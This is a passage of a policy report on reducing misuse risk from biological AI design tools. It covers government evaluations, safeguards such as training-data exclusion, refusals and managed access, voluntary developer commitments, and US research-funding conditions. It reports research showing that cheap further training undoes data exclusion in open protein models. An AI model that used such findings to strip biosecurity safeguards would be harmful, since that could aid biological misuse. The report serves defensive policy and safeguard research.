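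The Forum also wants testers to check whether agents can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers or restore abilities that a developer removed. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black likewise warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools. If they are right, assessors should be slower to treat restricted access as a reason to give a tool a reassuring rating.

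The Forum suggests that some developers of the most advanced models may be well placed to run these evaluations. They have the expertise and see new models first. But they also have a commercial interest in the results, so a government should be able to repeat the important tests itself.

Researchers have started to build tests of language models and biological models used together. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) observes that earlier biosecurity assessments mostly examined the two in isolation. It gives agents a protein-design task in several stages and scores each stage separately, which helps testers see where an agent gets stuck. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that existing tests typically either check for dangerous knowledge or give biological tools only a minor role in the task, and so fail to measure how much the tools increase an agent's abilities.

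To measure that, testers would need to compare how people perform in four conditions: with neither the tool nor the agent, with only the tool, with only the agent, and with both. If people do well only when they have both, restricting either one might be enough. If they do nearly as well with only the agent, restricting the tool would achieve little.

The drawback is the amount of work. Pairing thirteen Red tools with seven agents makes 91 pairs to test, and testing several tools together would add more. A new general-purpose model can also make an old result out of date even if the biological tool has not changed. Evaluators could keep the work manageable by testing each tool with only the strongest open-weight agent and the strongest closed one, which makes 26 pairs, and repeating the tests when a much more capable agent appears.

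### Which public bodies do this work

Britain is still recruiting people to assess these tools. In a job advertisement that closed on 6 September 2026, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, the AI Security Institute sought someone to evaluate specialised biological models, including design models. The researcher will also examine whether results on a computer carry over to experiments, and whether technical safeguards work. The post requires a high level of security clearance, for which applicants typically need about ten years' residence in the UK, and this must narrow an already small pool of candidates.

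In the United States, the obvious candidate to assess these tools is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that the Trump administration's plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. This arrangement works better for chatbots made by a handful of companies than for biological design tools made in scattered university laboratories.

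*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI lead tests of the most advanced design tools too, including non-commercial ones. It also warns that proposed budget cuts threaten the expertise at NIST and CAISI. Staff also leave, including Steph Guerra, who now works at RAND and told a RAND podcast that she had built up the government's capacity for national security evaluations of AI models while at NIST.

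Neither the AI Security Institute nor CAISI appears to have published an evaluation of a specialised biological model. They may have done some privately, and secrecy would be right for certain results, but without publication outsiders cannot judge how much either government knows. NIST's proxy study is still the clearest public contribution from a government body. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST also evaluates ways to reduce the risks of AI biodesign tools as part of its work on DNA screening.

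### When waiting is worth the cost

Closer assessment is easy to stop and cheap by government standards. Most salaries for the British post fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and even a team of such people with a laboratory budget would cost far less than a licensing system. The findings also help funders and regulators decide which tools deserve attention, and can prevent needless restrictions on useful tools that turn out to be of little concern.

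The main drawback of closer assessment is delay. A study is worth waiting for if it has a fair chance of changing the decision, and if deciding wrongly would do more harm than deciding late. The harm from delay depends largely on who holds the weights. A government that waits gives up little control over the eight Red tools that are already open source, although it may put off useful work on defences. Testers should generally start with the other five and with any powerful successor that its developer has not yet released, because those results could still affect who gets the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights in three months, a quick proxy test that leaves many questions open would be more useful than a thorough one-year study.

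Another danger is that studying the problem becomes a substitute for deciding. Commissioning a further assessment annoys neither scientists nor companies, and it lets a minister say that work is under way. Several signs suggest that another study will not change the decision:

- Officials cannot name a result that would lead them to act differently.
- The remaining disagreement is about how much risk to accept, or how many people would attempt an attack. No test of a tool can resolve either question.
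- The answer would require an experiment that nobody should carry out, such as making a modified virus to see whether it spreads between people.
- The developer is likely to release the weights or replace the tool before the study ends.
- The measure would be worthwhile whatever the study found. DNA screening is an example, since it also guards against people who use no AI.

Before commissioning a study, officials can write down which results would lead to which response and set a date for the decision. They should also agree on what to do if the results are inconclusive, because results from tests this new often will be.

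## Funding research on safeguards

Safeguards are technical or access measures that make a tool harder to misuse. If a closer assessment confirms that a tool is dangerous and no effective safeguard exists, the government can only leave the tool unrestricted or keep it from the scientists who need it. Research on safeguards can create options between those two. It makes sense to fund this research before writing rules, because a rule that requires an ineffective safeguard creates burdens without reducing the danger.

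In early 2025, it seemed reasonable to require anyone who published a powerful biological model to use data exclusion, which means leaving sensitive data out of the model's training. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 had both done so, and their tests suggested that it worked. By October 2026, researchers had shown that further training could cheaply reverse data exclusion in a widely used family of protein models. A 2025 law requiring every developer to exclude data would therefore have given the public less protection than its drafters expected.

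### How the main safeguards work

Developers apply data exclusion before they train a model. If they remove the genomes of viruses that infect people from the training data, the model should be poor at judging or designing such viruses and remain good at other tasks. The method is attractive for models with open weights because every copy has the same gap and the developer doesn't have to monitor users.

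*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique. The developer trains the model so that sensitive knowledge collects in a small part of it, then removes that part before release. The developer can reserve the complete version for trusted users. One team has tried this on language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

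Refusal means that a tool declines certain requests or withholds certain outputs. A developer can train the model to do this or add a separate filter. According to Rivera's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a report for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium in the United States, the developers of ESM3-open, the free version of the protein model ESM3, removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Refusals can also block legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same viral protein. In RAND's study of AI agents, two leading closed models blocked most of the work on viral proteins, whatever its purpose.

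Traceable marks help people recognise AI-made designs. To add a watermark, a tool chooses among roughly equivalent options in a pattern that someone with the key can detect. Developers can also attach metadata, such as a record of which tool made a sequence and what it is for. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists among its projects a metadata standard that would help DNA makers understand the intended function of AI-generated sequences. A mark could help an investigator trace a design or a company decide which orders need a closer look. A missing mark proves little, because an attacker can use a tool that adds none.

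Managed access means checking users' identity and purpose before giving them a tool or its riskier functions. The developer often keeps the model's weights on its own server and lets users run the model through an application programming interface (API) without downloading it. The developer can then watch for unusual use, close an account or improve a filter.

These safeguards depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because a thief who copies them can use the model as freely as someone who downloads an open one. A developer can limit how many people are able to copy the weights, and can run the model in a protected environment that prevents their export. Such security matters most for tools whose weights are not yet public. A university laboratory would struggle to provide it alone. Rivera suggests using the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already protect classified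 research.

### What excluding viruses did to Evo 2

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained their model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophage genomes in the training data and checked the effect of the exclusion in three ways.

The first check used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next letter in a sequence. Evo 2's perplexity was high on eukaryotic viruses, so it had learned little about them. For the second, Brixi and colleagues compared the model's scores for mutations in human virus proteins with the mutations' effects measured in the laboratory. They found no correlation, although Evo 2 was competitive with the best comparable models on bacterial and human proteins. Finally, they tried to make the model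 generate human virus proteins, and the results were "effectively random".

These are good reasons to think that Evo 2 was of little use for designing human viruses on the day of its release. They don't show how much of that weakness came from excluding the viruses from its training data, because nobody had trained a version with them. ESM3 allows a better comparison. Rivera reports that ESM3-open was significantly worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations than a version trained on unfiltered data, while its general performance hardly suffered.

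Brixi and colleagues warned that later training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. They also published the weights, training code and training data, so others could attempt such training. By March 2026, people had downloaded Evo 2 models from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 100,000 times, according to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*.

### Whether the exclusion lasts

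In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues trained Evo 2 further and found that it regained some of the abilities its developers had tried to withhold. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, shares some of the same authors and reports that the retrained model made better predictions about human viruses than the original. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which also tested Evo 2, likewise found that data exclusion has limits as a security measure. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could determine what share of the lost ability the further training had restored.

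Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, solved this problem by training their own models from scratch. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without various sets of viral proteins. They could then attribute any difference in performance to the exclusion with much more confidence.

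Excluding viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, and the effect was greater in larger models. One test measured how well a model ranked mutations by their effect, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with experiments and 0 is no relation. From the smallest model size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when it did not. Scores on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases. A developer could therefore exclude viral data with almost no loss of performance on other proteins.

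However, most of the average decline came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. This was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the largest model's predictions about mutations had become worse. A regulator who saw only the average might think that exclusion protected equally against every kind of virus.

Narrow exclusion was fairly efficient. Excluding proteins from human-infecting viruses removed 0.11% of the training entries, while excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%, or 42 times as many. In a mid-sized model, the broader exclusion weakened performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. If this holds for other models, developers may be able to get much of the benefit without withholding data on plant viruses or bacteriophages.

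Further training undid the protection, restoring almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing cost less than $80. The cost rose with the size of the model, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Their estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant protein data are already public.

For open models, excluding data from training is still better than most alternatives. Maiwald and colleagues cite studies of language models which found that undoing data exclusion takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing a refusal trained into a finished model.

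The study covers one type of model, and the researchers trained each version only once. It measured how well the models make predictions about viral proteins, but no established test links that ability to how much this kind of model would help someone cause harm. Nobody has shown that the exclusion made the models safer in practice, or that the retrained ones were dangerous.

### Why it matters where the model runs

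A government should judge a safeguard by where the model will run. On a hosted service, the developer controls the filter, sees the requests and can shut out a user. These measures can work until the weights are released, when the developer loses that control and users can also strip out watermarks. Excluding hazardous data from training still limits a copied model, but on present evidence a modest amount of retraining can undo it.

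Rivera reached the same view before the 2026 study appeared. He argues that excluding data works only when combined with control over the finished model, and notes that people retrained Evo 1, Evo 2's predecessor, on viral genomes shortly after its release. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments may need to control access to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to data controls, because their models performed well on a family of viruses only after training on it, and training on other families was not enough.

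Regulators should therefore not accept data exclusion alone as a reason to publish the weights of a high-risk tool. Excluding data may still be worthwhile for lower-risk tools, because it hinders other research little and retraining takes some skill. Retraining is requiring less skill as coding agents do more of the work.

Withholding a model's weights is not always enough either. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can rebuild the model. Computing power is a small obstacle for a model like RoseTTAFold, which cost about $10,000 to train. Managed access to such a tool would also have to cover the data or some essential part of the code.

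### Managed access in practice

In their framework for NTI, Carter and Butchello set the strictness of the checks according to how much the tool could help with misuse and whether the user gets the full model or only hosted access.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
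| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

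At Level 2, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and the user's affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At Level 3, someone might call the user or look at an identity document, then check for publications or other links to science. Level 4 adds a check of the project, for example by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague. Hosted access uses the checks from one level below because the developer can oversee use.

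The framework is stricter than current practice. Evo 2 is a broad genome model that researchers have used to design working bacteriophages, so it would probably belong at Level 2 or above. Only identifiable users could then get its weights, which the Arc Institute released to everyone.

Rivera thinks managed access is the wrong measure for today's tools. In September 2025 he argued that without an agreed account of the threats, nobody could say which tools needed it or who should be given access. Hosting a tool is too expensive for most academic groups, which also have no staff to judge the intentions of people who request access. Restrictions make it harder for other scientists to review a model, combine it with other software or train it further on their own data. They may also lead researchers to waste effort on duplicating restricted tools, as when OpenFold was built to reproduce AlphaFold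 2 in a more open form.

Carter and Butchello answer some of Rivera's objections. Their framework leaves the least risky tools open, and they expect fewer tools at Levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. Hosting can also widen access, because many biologists have neither the computers nor the programming skill to run an open model, and some APIs let users train a model further without seeing its weights. They also draw on the misuse scenarios in the *Global Risk Index*, which came out in the same month as Rivera's report and supplies part of the account of threats he found missing. His objection about cost still stands, and they largely share it. Small organisations told them about hosting bills and legal fees, while staff at US national laboratories were confident they could manage even very large models.

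Funding a platform does not ensure that scientists will trust it. Checks on users' legitimacy tend to favour well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. If the US government ran a platform, some foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to use it. One person Carter and Butchello consulted said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A government that pays for a platform may therefore do better to let a university or an international body run it.

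The framework is based on case studies, interviews and a workshop rather than a trial. Nobody has yet shown how many malicious applicants such checks would stop, or how many legitimate ones they would turn away. Researchers could measure both by sending test applications, some with false identities, to a platform that had agreed to the exercise.

### What a research programme should specify

A call for proposals should begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the tool, what they would try to do, and what skills and access they would have. Identity checks and a filter might stop a curious student from misusing a hosted service, but they would do nothing against a skilled team with its own copy of the model. Rivera wants US security, health and energy agencies to write these threat models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That seems right, because governments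 have intelligence about attackers that academic researchers lack.

The programme should also pay somebody other than the inventors to test each safeguard. Brixi and colleagues worked with outside experts and tested Evo 2 more thoroughly than most developers test their models, but only later studies established how well the exclusion withstood further training. Testers should report the money, time and skill needed to undo a safeguard, as well as whether it passed. They also need a comparison model without the safeguard, which is expensive to train and may need government funding. Maiwald and colleagues set a good precedent by publishing their conclusions but not the trained models, the filtered and withheld data, or the code for the further training.

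The loss of scientific usefulness is hard to measure. Maiwald and colleagues counted worse performance on viral proteins as success and worse performance on other proteins as harm. But vaccine designers need a model that performs well on viral proteins, so what the study counted as success would harm their work. A funder should require tests on vaccine and antiviral work and ask researchers in those fields what they would lose.

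The programme should also account for the flexibility that researchers lose to safeguards. To design the bacteriophages, scientists first trained the Evo models further on thousands of related phage genomes. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. A safeguard that blocked all further training would have prevented this project.

Finally, a safeguard has to be cheap enough for a small laboratory to use. Carter and Butchello found that no standard licensing agreements exist for biological tools, so each group has to pay for its own legal work. A government could commission a few templates for very little. It could also fund simple software for checking users, and pay for maintenance after the original grant ends.

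### Who pays for this work now

Britain is funding some of the testing. Maiwald and colleagues ran their study on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, and the AI Security Institute has advertised for a scientist whose duties include assessing technical safeguards. The much larger sum for the new AI Biosecurity Lab will go first to detection and medicine.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation supported Rivera's work. Rivera also describes two federal initiatives, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot and an Energy Department programme called FASST, that have components for hosting classified or high-risk models. These could be used for managed access, but they are general research facilities, not programmes for inventing or testing safeguards. NTI's presentation *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* recommends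 that the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health fund platforms for design tools.

Much of the remaining effort comes from outside government. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic organisation, funded NTI's framework, and NTI plans a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is building tiered access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a platform for researchers, tool developers, health officials and vaccine makers. Governments could learn a good deal by helping to evaluate these projects before starting their own.

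### Whether the money is well spent

Funding safeguard research imposes no requirements on scientists and leaves them free to publish. The research is useful even when a safeguard fails, as the work on data exclusion was. If officials later want to regulate, they will know which measures work, what they cost and who would bear the burden. Even Rivera, who opposes managed access for current tools, wants public money for the infrastructure because he expects riskier tools within a few years. A government can therefore fund a platform without first resolving his disagreement with NTI.

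Funding for safeguards research is wasted if developers ignore the results, as many may under a purely voluntary system. Carter and Butchello suggest offering free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures. This is sensible because hosting costs are one of the main obstacles, and the offer would reach academic groups that don't benefit from a technology company's budget. It would have less effect on developers who object to restrictions on principle, or whose journals require open code and data.

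New safeguards also cannot reduce the risks from tools that are already public, such as Evo 2 and the open-source Red tools. They would apply only to future models, so the case for funding this research is strongest where officials expect the next generation to be considerably more capable than the tools anyone can already download.

A weak safeguard can also do harm by persuading a developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. Funders can reduce this risk by asking for independent test results on the safeguard before release.

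## Issuing voluntary guidance

Safeguards reduce risk only if developers use them, and governments can encourage this with voluntary guidance. Officials could build on the promises that protein designers wrote for themselves in 2024. But those promises leave each developer to judge its own risks, and few developers of biological tools report any assessment or safeguard. Guidance is still worth issuing, mainly because it can produce the methods and reviewers that later rules will need.

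### What protein designers promised in 2024

In October 2023, David Baker's Institute for Protein Design held a meeting on AI safety. The meeting led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), a statement dated 8 March 2024 that contains ten voluntary commitments. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries initially signed it, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). It had 154 signatories a week later, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), and 186 by 24 April 2025.

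Signatories promise to keep evaluating their software and to try to mitigate all "meaningful" risks. Openness remains the default, but suggested measures include testing systems before release, resolving any risks the tests reveal, and limiting a system's release if its developers cannot resolve those risks. Signatories also promise to report concerning research, review risks at regular secure meetings, and buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders.

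The promise about DNA is the easiest to check because laboratories keep purchase records, but the promise about risk is much harder because each signatory decides which risks are meaningful. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, which released Evo 2, is a signatory. Evo 2's developers published the weights despite their own warning that further training might get around the data exclusion. Publishing them was compatible with the commitments if the developers thought the remaining risk was small. A more cautious signatory could also have complied by withholding the weights.

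The scientists signed as individuals, and UW Medicine notes that a signature does not imply an institution's endorsement. The universities and companies that own the tools have therefore made no commitment. GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signers. Two appear on the 2025 list, but their signatures do not bind the company.

Rivera reports that at a follow-up workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design on a computer is not a hazard until someone makes it. He agrees that a design can't do harm until someone makes it, but he expects better tools to reduce the laboratory testing needed to find one that works, and thinks it more effective to identify a threat at the design stage. Guidance has to address this disagreement, because developers who think designs are harmless will see little reason to assess a design tool. *Responsible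 Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), published that June, lists the actions the workshop recommended for scientists, policy specialists and funders.

### What governments have issued so far

As of October 2026, no government appears to have issued guidance specifically for developers of biological tools. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) mentions British guidance from 2024 that advises firms on reducing the risk of accidental or deliberate misuse, but that description could also fit guidance on screening DNA orders. The closest official text may be UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*, a joint statement by British research funders. Its examples of risky work include computational redesign of the genes that make an organism cause disease, and unrestricted access to predictive technologies. But it covers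 research in general rather than the release of AI tools.

The guidelines that Smith and colleagues proposed for Britain would be more specific. They would help prevent developers from releasing risky tools without suitable mitigation. The government would look for other ways to encourage compliance while it relied on voluntary commitments. Its regular risk assessments would help determine which standards applied to each tool, so developers of low-risk tools need not face the same requests as developers of Red ones.

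INHR, an organisation with an office in Geneva, made a broader proposal in *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which it submitted to a UN meeting that December. It recommends that governments develop guidelines to help developers recognise and reduce the most serious risks, and that they compare the benefits and dangers of different ways of releasing a model. The 20 recommendations have 14 endorsers, including INHR itself, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and St Petersburg State University. Support from American, Chinese and Russian institutions suggests that such guidelines could be acceptable in several of the countries that build the tools. But none of the endorsers is a government, and the recommendations do not set out the guidelines in detail.

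### What guidance should ask of developers

Developers should assess a tool at least twice. The first assessment should come before training, while they can still leave out sensitive data. The second should come before they submit a paper or post any code, because a publication deadline makes it harder to change their plans. They should assess the tool again if they add a new kind of data or if AI agents make it much easier to use.

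People who adapt someone else's model need the same advice. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey, found that 253 of 1,196 models were adaptations of existing ones, including 58 based on the ESM-2 family. Further training a harmless model on laboratory data about viruses may give it a capability that its original developers never assessed.

At least one reviewer should come from outside the group and have no stake in the paper. The 2024 commitments call for evaluation by scientists with relevant expertise, which could include the developers themselves. Many universities have biosafety officers, but they may know more about laboratories than about AI models, so a government could keep a list of specialists willing to help. The government should also give developers a common list of sensitive data types. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes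 an initial classification and argues against leaving each developer to make these decisions alone.

A checklist that authors fill in themselves does not replace outside review. Two 2026 papers on biological design include the same author checklist, which asks about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. Both papers answer "N/A", meaning that the work poses no such risk. *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (2026) gives a one-sentence reason, that it releases no data or models of potential concern. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) explains in more detail that it releases no new pretrained model, and adds that any released code will come with a note calling for expert review and biosafety screening before experiments. Both answers may well be right,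 but they are the authors' own judgements. Guidance should ask for the reasoning behind each answer and the name of an outside reviewer.

Developers should disclose that they assessed the tool, who reviewed it and what they changed as a result. They should share sensitive data, and any test results that would help a reader misuse the tool, only with trusted reviewers or the government. Guidance could adopt Epoch AI's rule that a risk assessment must describe something the developers did, so a statement that benefits outweigh risks does not count.

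A staged release starts with access that the developer can withdraw. A group might first offer a hosted version, then share the weights with identifiable researchers, and finally post them publicly if no serious concern has emerged. The group should set a date and a test for each stage in advance. If the model would be cheap to rebuild, the group should withhold the training code or data along with the weights. The access levels proposed by Carter and Butchello could help a group decide what to share with whom. Many developers may still be able to stage their releases, since Epoch AI found open weights for only about 23% of models. A government that recommends hosting should help academic groups pay for it.

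Guidance should name an office to receive concerns. The 2024 signatories promise to report worrying practices to "appropriate authorities" but don't name any. A doctoral student who thinks a supervisor is about to release something dangerous needs to know whom to call and whether the call will stay confidential. Developers also need a way to report problems with their own tools without fear of punishment.

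### A worked checklist for a university group

Suppose a university group has adapted an open protein model to design proteins that block snake toxins, for use in antivenoms. The group plans to submit a paper in two months. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Check before release | What the antivenom group does |
|---|---|
| What is the worst plausible misuse? | Asks whether the model could also help someone alter a toxin, and decides that it might |
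| What does the model add to tools that anyone can already use? | Compares it with the best free tool on harmless proteins and finds little difference |
| Does the training data include anything sensitive? | Finds that its own unpublished measurements on toxins could give the model an advantage there |
| Who outside the group has reviewed this? | Sends a short summary to the biosafety officer and to a toxin specialist at another university |
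| Who gets access, and when? | Publishes the paper, gives the weights to identifiable researchers on request, and reconsiders open release after six months |
| What will the paper leave out? | Describes the review and the access rules, but withholds the toxin measurements and the reviewers' detailed findings |
| Who handles concerns afterwards? | Names a contact, and will repeat the checks if it adds data or a much more capable AI agent appears |

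A group whose industrial enzyme model was trained only on public data might finish the first three checks in an afternoon and need only a brief outside review. Requiring the full procedure from everyone would waste the time of scientists whose tools pose little danger, and would probably lose their cooperation.

RAND's planned calculator could help with the early checks. Developers would enter their model's characteristics and how they plan to release it, and receive a risk estimate and pointers to voluntary safeguards. The antivenom group could compare the estimates for open weights and restricted access before choosing between them. RAND says the calculator will not be a safety certificate, but some developers will be tempted to treat a low score as one. They could also get a lower score by describing their model too favourably. Experts could measure both problems by independently scoring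 a sample of the same tools.

### How many developers use safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguard. Villalobos and Atanasov, who work with Epoch AI, reported a similar figure in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025). Fewer than 3% of the more than 360 models they surveyed had safeguards, although the most capable models tended to have more.

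Epoch AI's 2026 survey is larger and covers models released since September 2024, six months after the protein designers made their commitments. Language models narrowed roughly 34,000 search results down to papers that introduced relevant models. Of the 1,196 models in the final sample, 3.2% had a documented safeguard and 2.5% a documented risk assessment. These figures are higher than they would be for biological tools alone, because the sample includes leading general-purpose models, 95% of which have safeguards. Among the rest, only 1.4%, or about 17 models, do.

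The two surveys don't show that safeguards became rarer, because the first concentrated on frontier models, while the second also tried to cover the many less prominent ones. The 2026 figure may also be somewhat too low. Epoch AI's staff checked by hand every model that the software flagged as having a safeguard, but they fully reviewed only 72 models, so they could have missed safeguards in the others. Developers may also have taken precautions they never wrote about.

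Most of these models may not need a safeguard, so the low share that have one is not alarming in itself. The low share with a risk assessment is more worrying, because a developer who has not assessed a model has no good basis for deciding that it needs no safeguard. The 2024 signatories also promised to communicate the risks of their research, and the suggested way to do this is to disclose risks and mitigation when publishing software. If this were normal practice in the field, more papers would mention an assessment.

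Support for the commitments is also uneven. Only six of the 186 signatories list an institution in China, although Epoch AI found that the United States and China together produce most of the models.

### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Governments can issue guidance quickly. The protein designers went from their first meeting to a published statement in about five months, and a ministry could adapt that text without new legislation. Guidance also relies on developers, who know what went into a model long before an outsider can read the paper. Officials can delete a recommended test if it turns out to be useless, which is valuable while specialists still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, adds that academic developers may resist closed models but could be receptive to a culture of responsibility.

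In *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues call the protein designers' statement a crucial first step, and two of them signed it as supporters. But they think voluntary assessment will not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risk. They note that society does not rely on voluntary agreements alone to protect people in medical research or to keep live Ebola virus contained. They propose a law covering a narrow set of advanced models.

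Good guidance could ease two of those three problems by setting out a standard method and putting developers in touch with reviewers. It would do little about the pressure to publish. A group that waits six weeks for a review may lose the credit to a rival that doesn't, and guidance gives the rival no reason to slow down.

Halstead objects that developers are too numerous and dispersed for all of them to comply. This matters most where several tools do the same job. If nine groups withhold a model and a tenth posts an equivalent one, anyone intent on misuse will use the tenth group's model. But if one group is well ahead of the others, its decision to withhold a model can delay wider access even if nobody else follows the guidance. Officials should therefore put more effort into persuading the few groups with the most worrying capabilities than into getting many developers to sign on.

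Supporters can reply that guidance builds the standards that a later law would rely on. A regulator cannot sensibly enforce a duty to assess risk until someone has developed the tests and trained people to judge the results. Smith and colleagues make a similar argument for starting with guidelines. Bloomfield and colleagues offer some support by describing how scientists and policymakers jointly developed the principles and regulations for research on human subjects. Aharony reports that NTI and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI have recently started a working group on how to evaluate biological models.

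The reply is persuasive if the government uses what it learns from guidance to write better rules, but much less so if ministers cite the guidance as a reason to put off rules indefinitely. International guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology have suffered from weak enforcement and inadequate funding, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. INHR asks governments to consider mandates where competition between companies keeps good practice from spreading.

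### How to tell that guidance has failed

Officials should decide what would count as failure before they publish the guidance, and set a date for checking. Eighteen months would give most groups time to release at least one model. Any of these results would be a good reason to consider firmer measures:

- Most developers of high-risk tools cannot show that anyone outside their group reviewed the tool before release.
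- Independent experts often rate tools as considerably riskier than the developers did.
- A developer publishes the weights of a high-risk tool despite a reviewer's unresolved warning.
- Developers who restrict access lose their users to equivalent tools that nobody has assessed.

To measure the success of voluntary guidance, a government that has obtained the names in the *Global Risk Index* could ask the developers of the 28 Red and Amber tools what they did before their latest release. This would be a better measure than the share of all biological models with a safeguard, which depends mostly on tools that may not need one. The government could also compare signatories of the 2024 commitments with other developers in Epoch AI's database. The database's safeguard records are available on request to people with a legitimate interest. If signatories report assessments no more often than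 comparable non-signatories, the commitments have probably changed very little.

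## Attaching conditions to research funding and sensitive data

Developers can ignore voluntary guidance without penalty. A government can go further without passing a general law by refusing research funding or access to sensitive data to anyone who rejects its conditions. The United States already attaches biosecurity conditions to research grants, but its policy on high-risk research, released in July 2026, barely covers the training and release of AI models. A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would affect models indirectly, by controlling the virus data that the most worrying ones would need.

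### How a funding condition works

A funding condition is a duty that a research institution accepts as part of a grant. The institution usually has to set up a committee to check its own scientists' projects. If the institution breaks the condition, the funder can stop paying and reject later applications.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long made laboratory safety a condition of its grants. To receive funding, an institution must follow NIH's rules on genetically altered material, which require it to register a biosafety committee. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing registration with a written assurance that the institution will comply with the rules. Each assurance would need NIH's approval and would last four years.

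An agency can add a condition fairly quickly because the contracts and committees already exist. Funders have often acted before legislatures. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* gives the example of protections for people in medical research, which NIH pioneered at its own hospital. Losing federal grants is also a heavier penalty than most fines for a university that depends on them.

### What the July 2026 policy covers

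The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The ban covers work with a disease-causing agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes. These include making the agent spread more easily, weakening the effect of a vaccine and recreating an extinct agent.

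If a project only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an agency may still fund it after an independent review. The policy also bars federal money for research in "countries of concern" or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern. Other risky research abroad needs a risk assessment first.

The policy replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, along with the oversight set out in documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement took more than fourteen months. Governments can write funding conditions quickly, but a new administration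 can discard them as fast.

For each project, the lead scientist states in writing whether the work meets either definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If the work might qualify, a committee of at least five qualified members helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to prevent the dangerous outcome. A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the funding agency decides.

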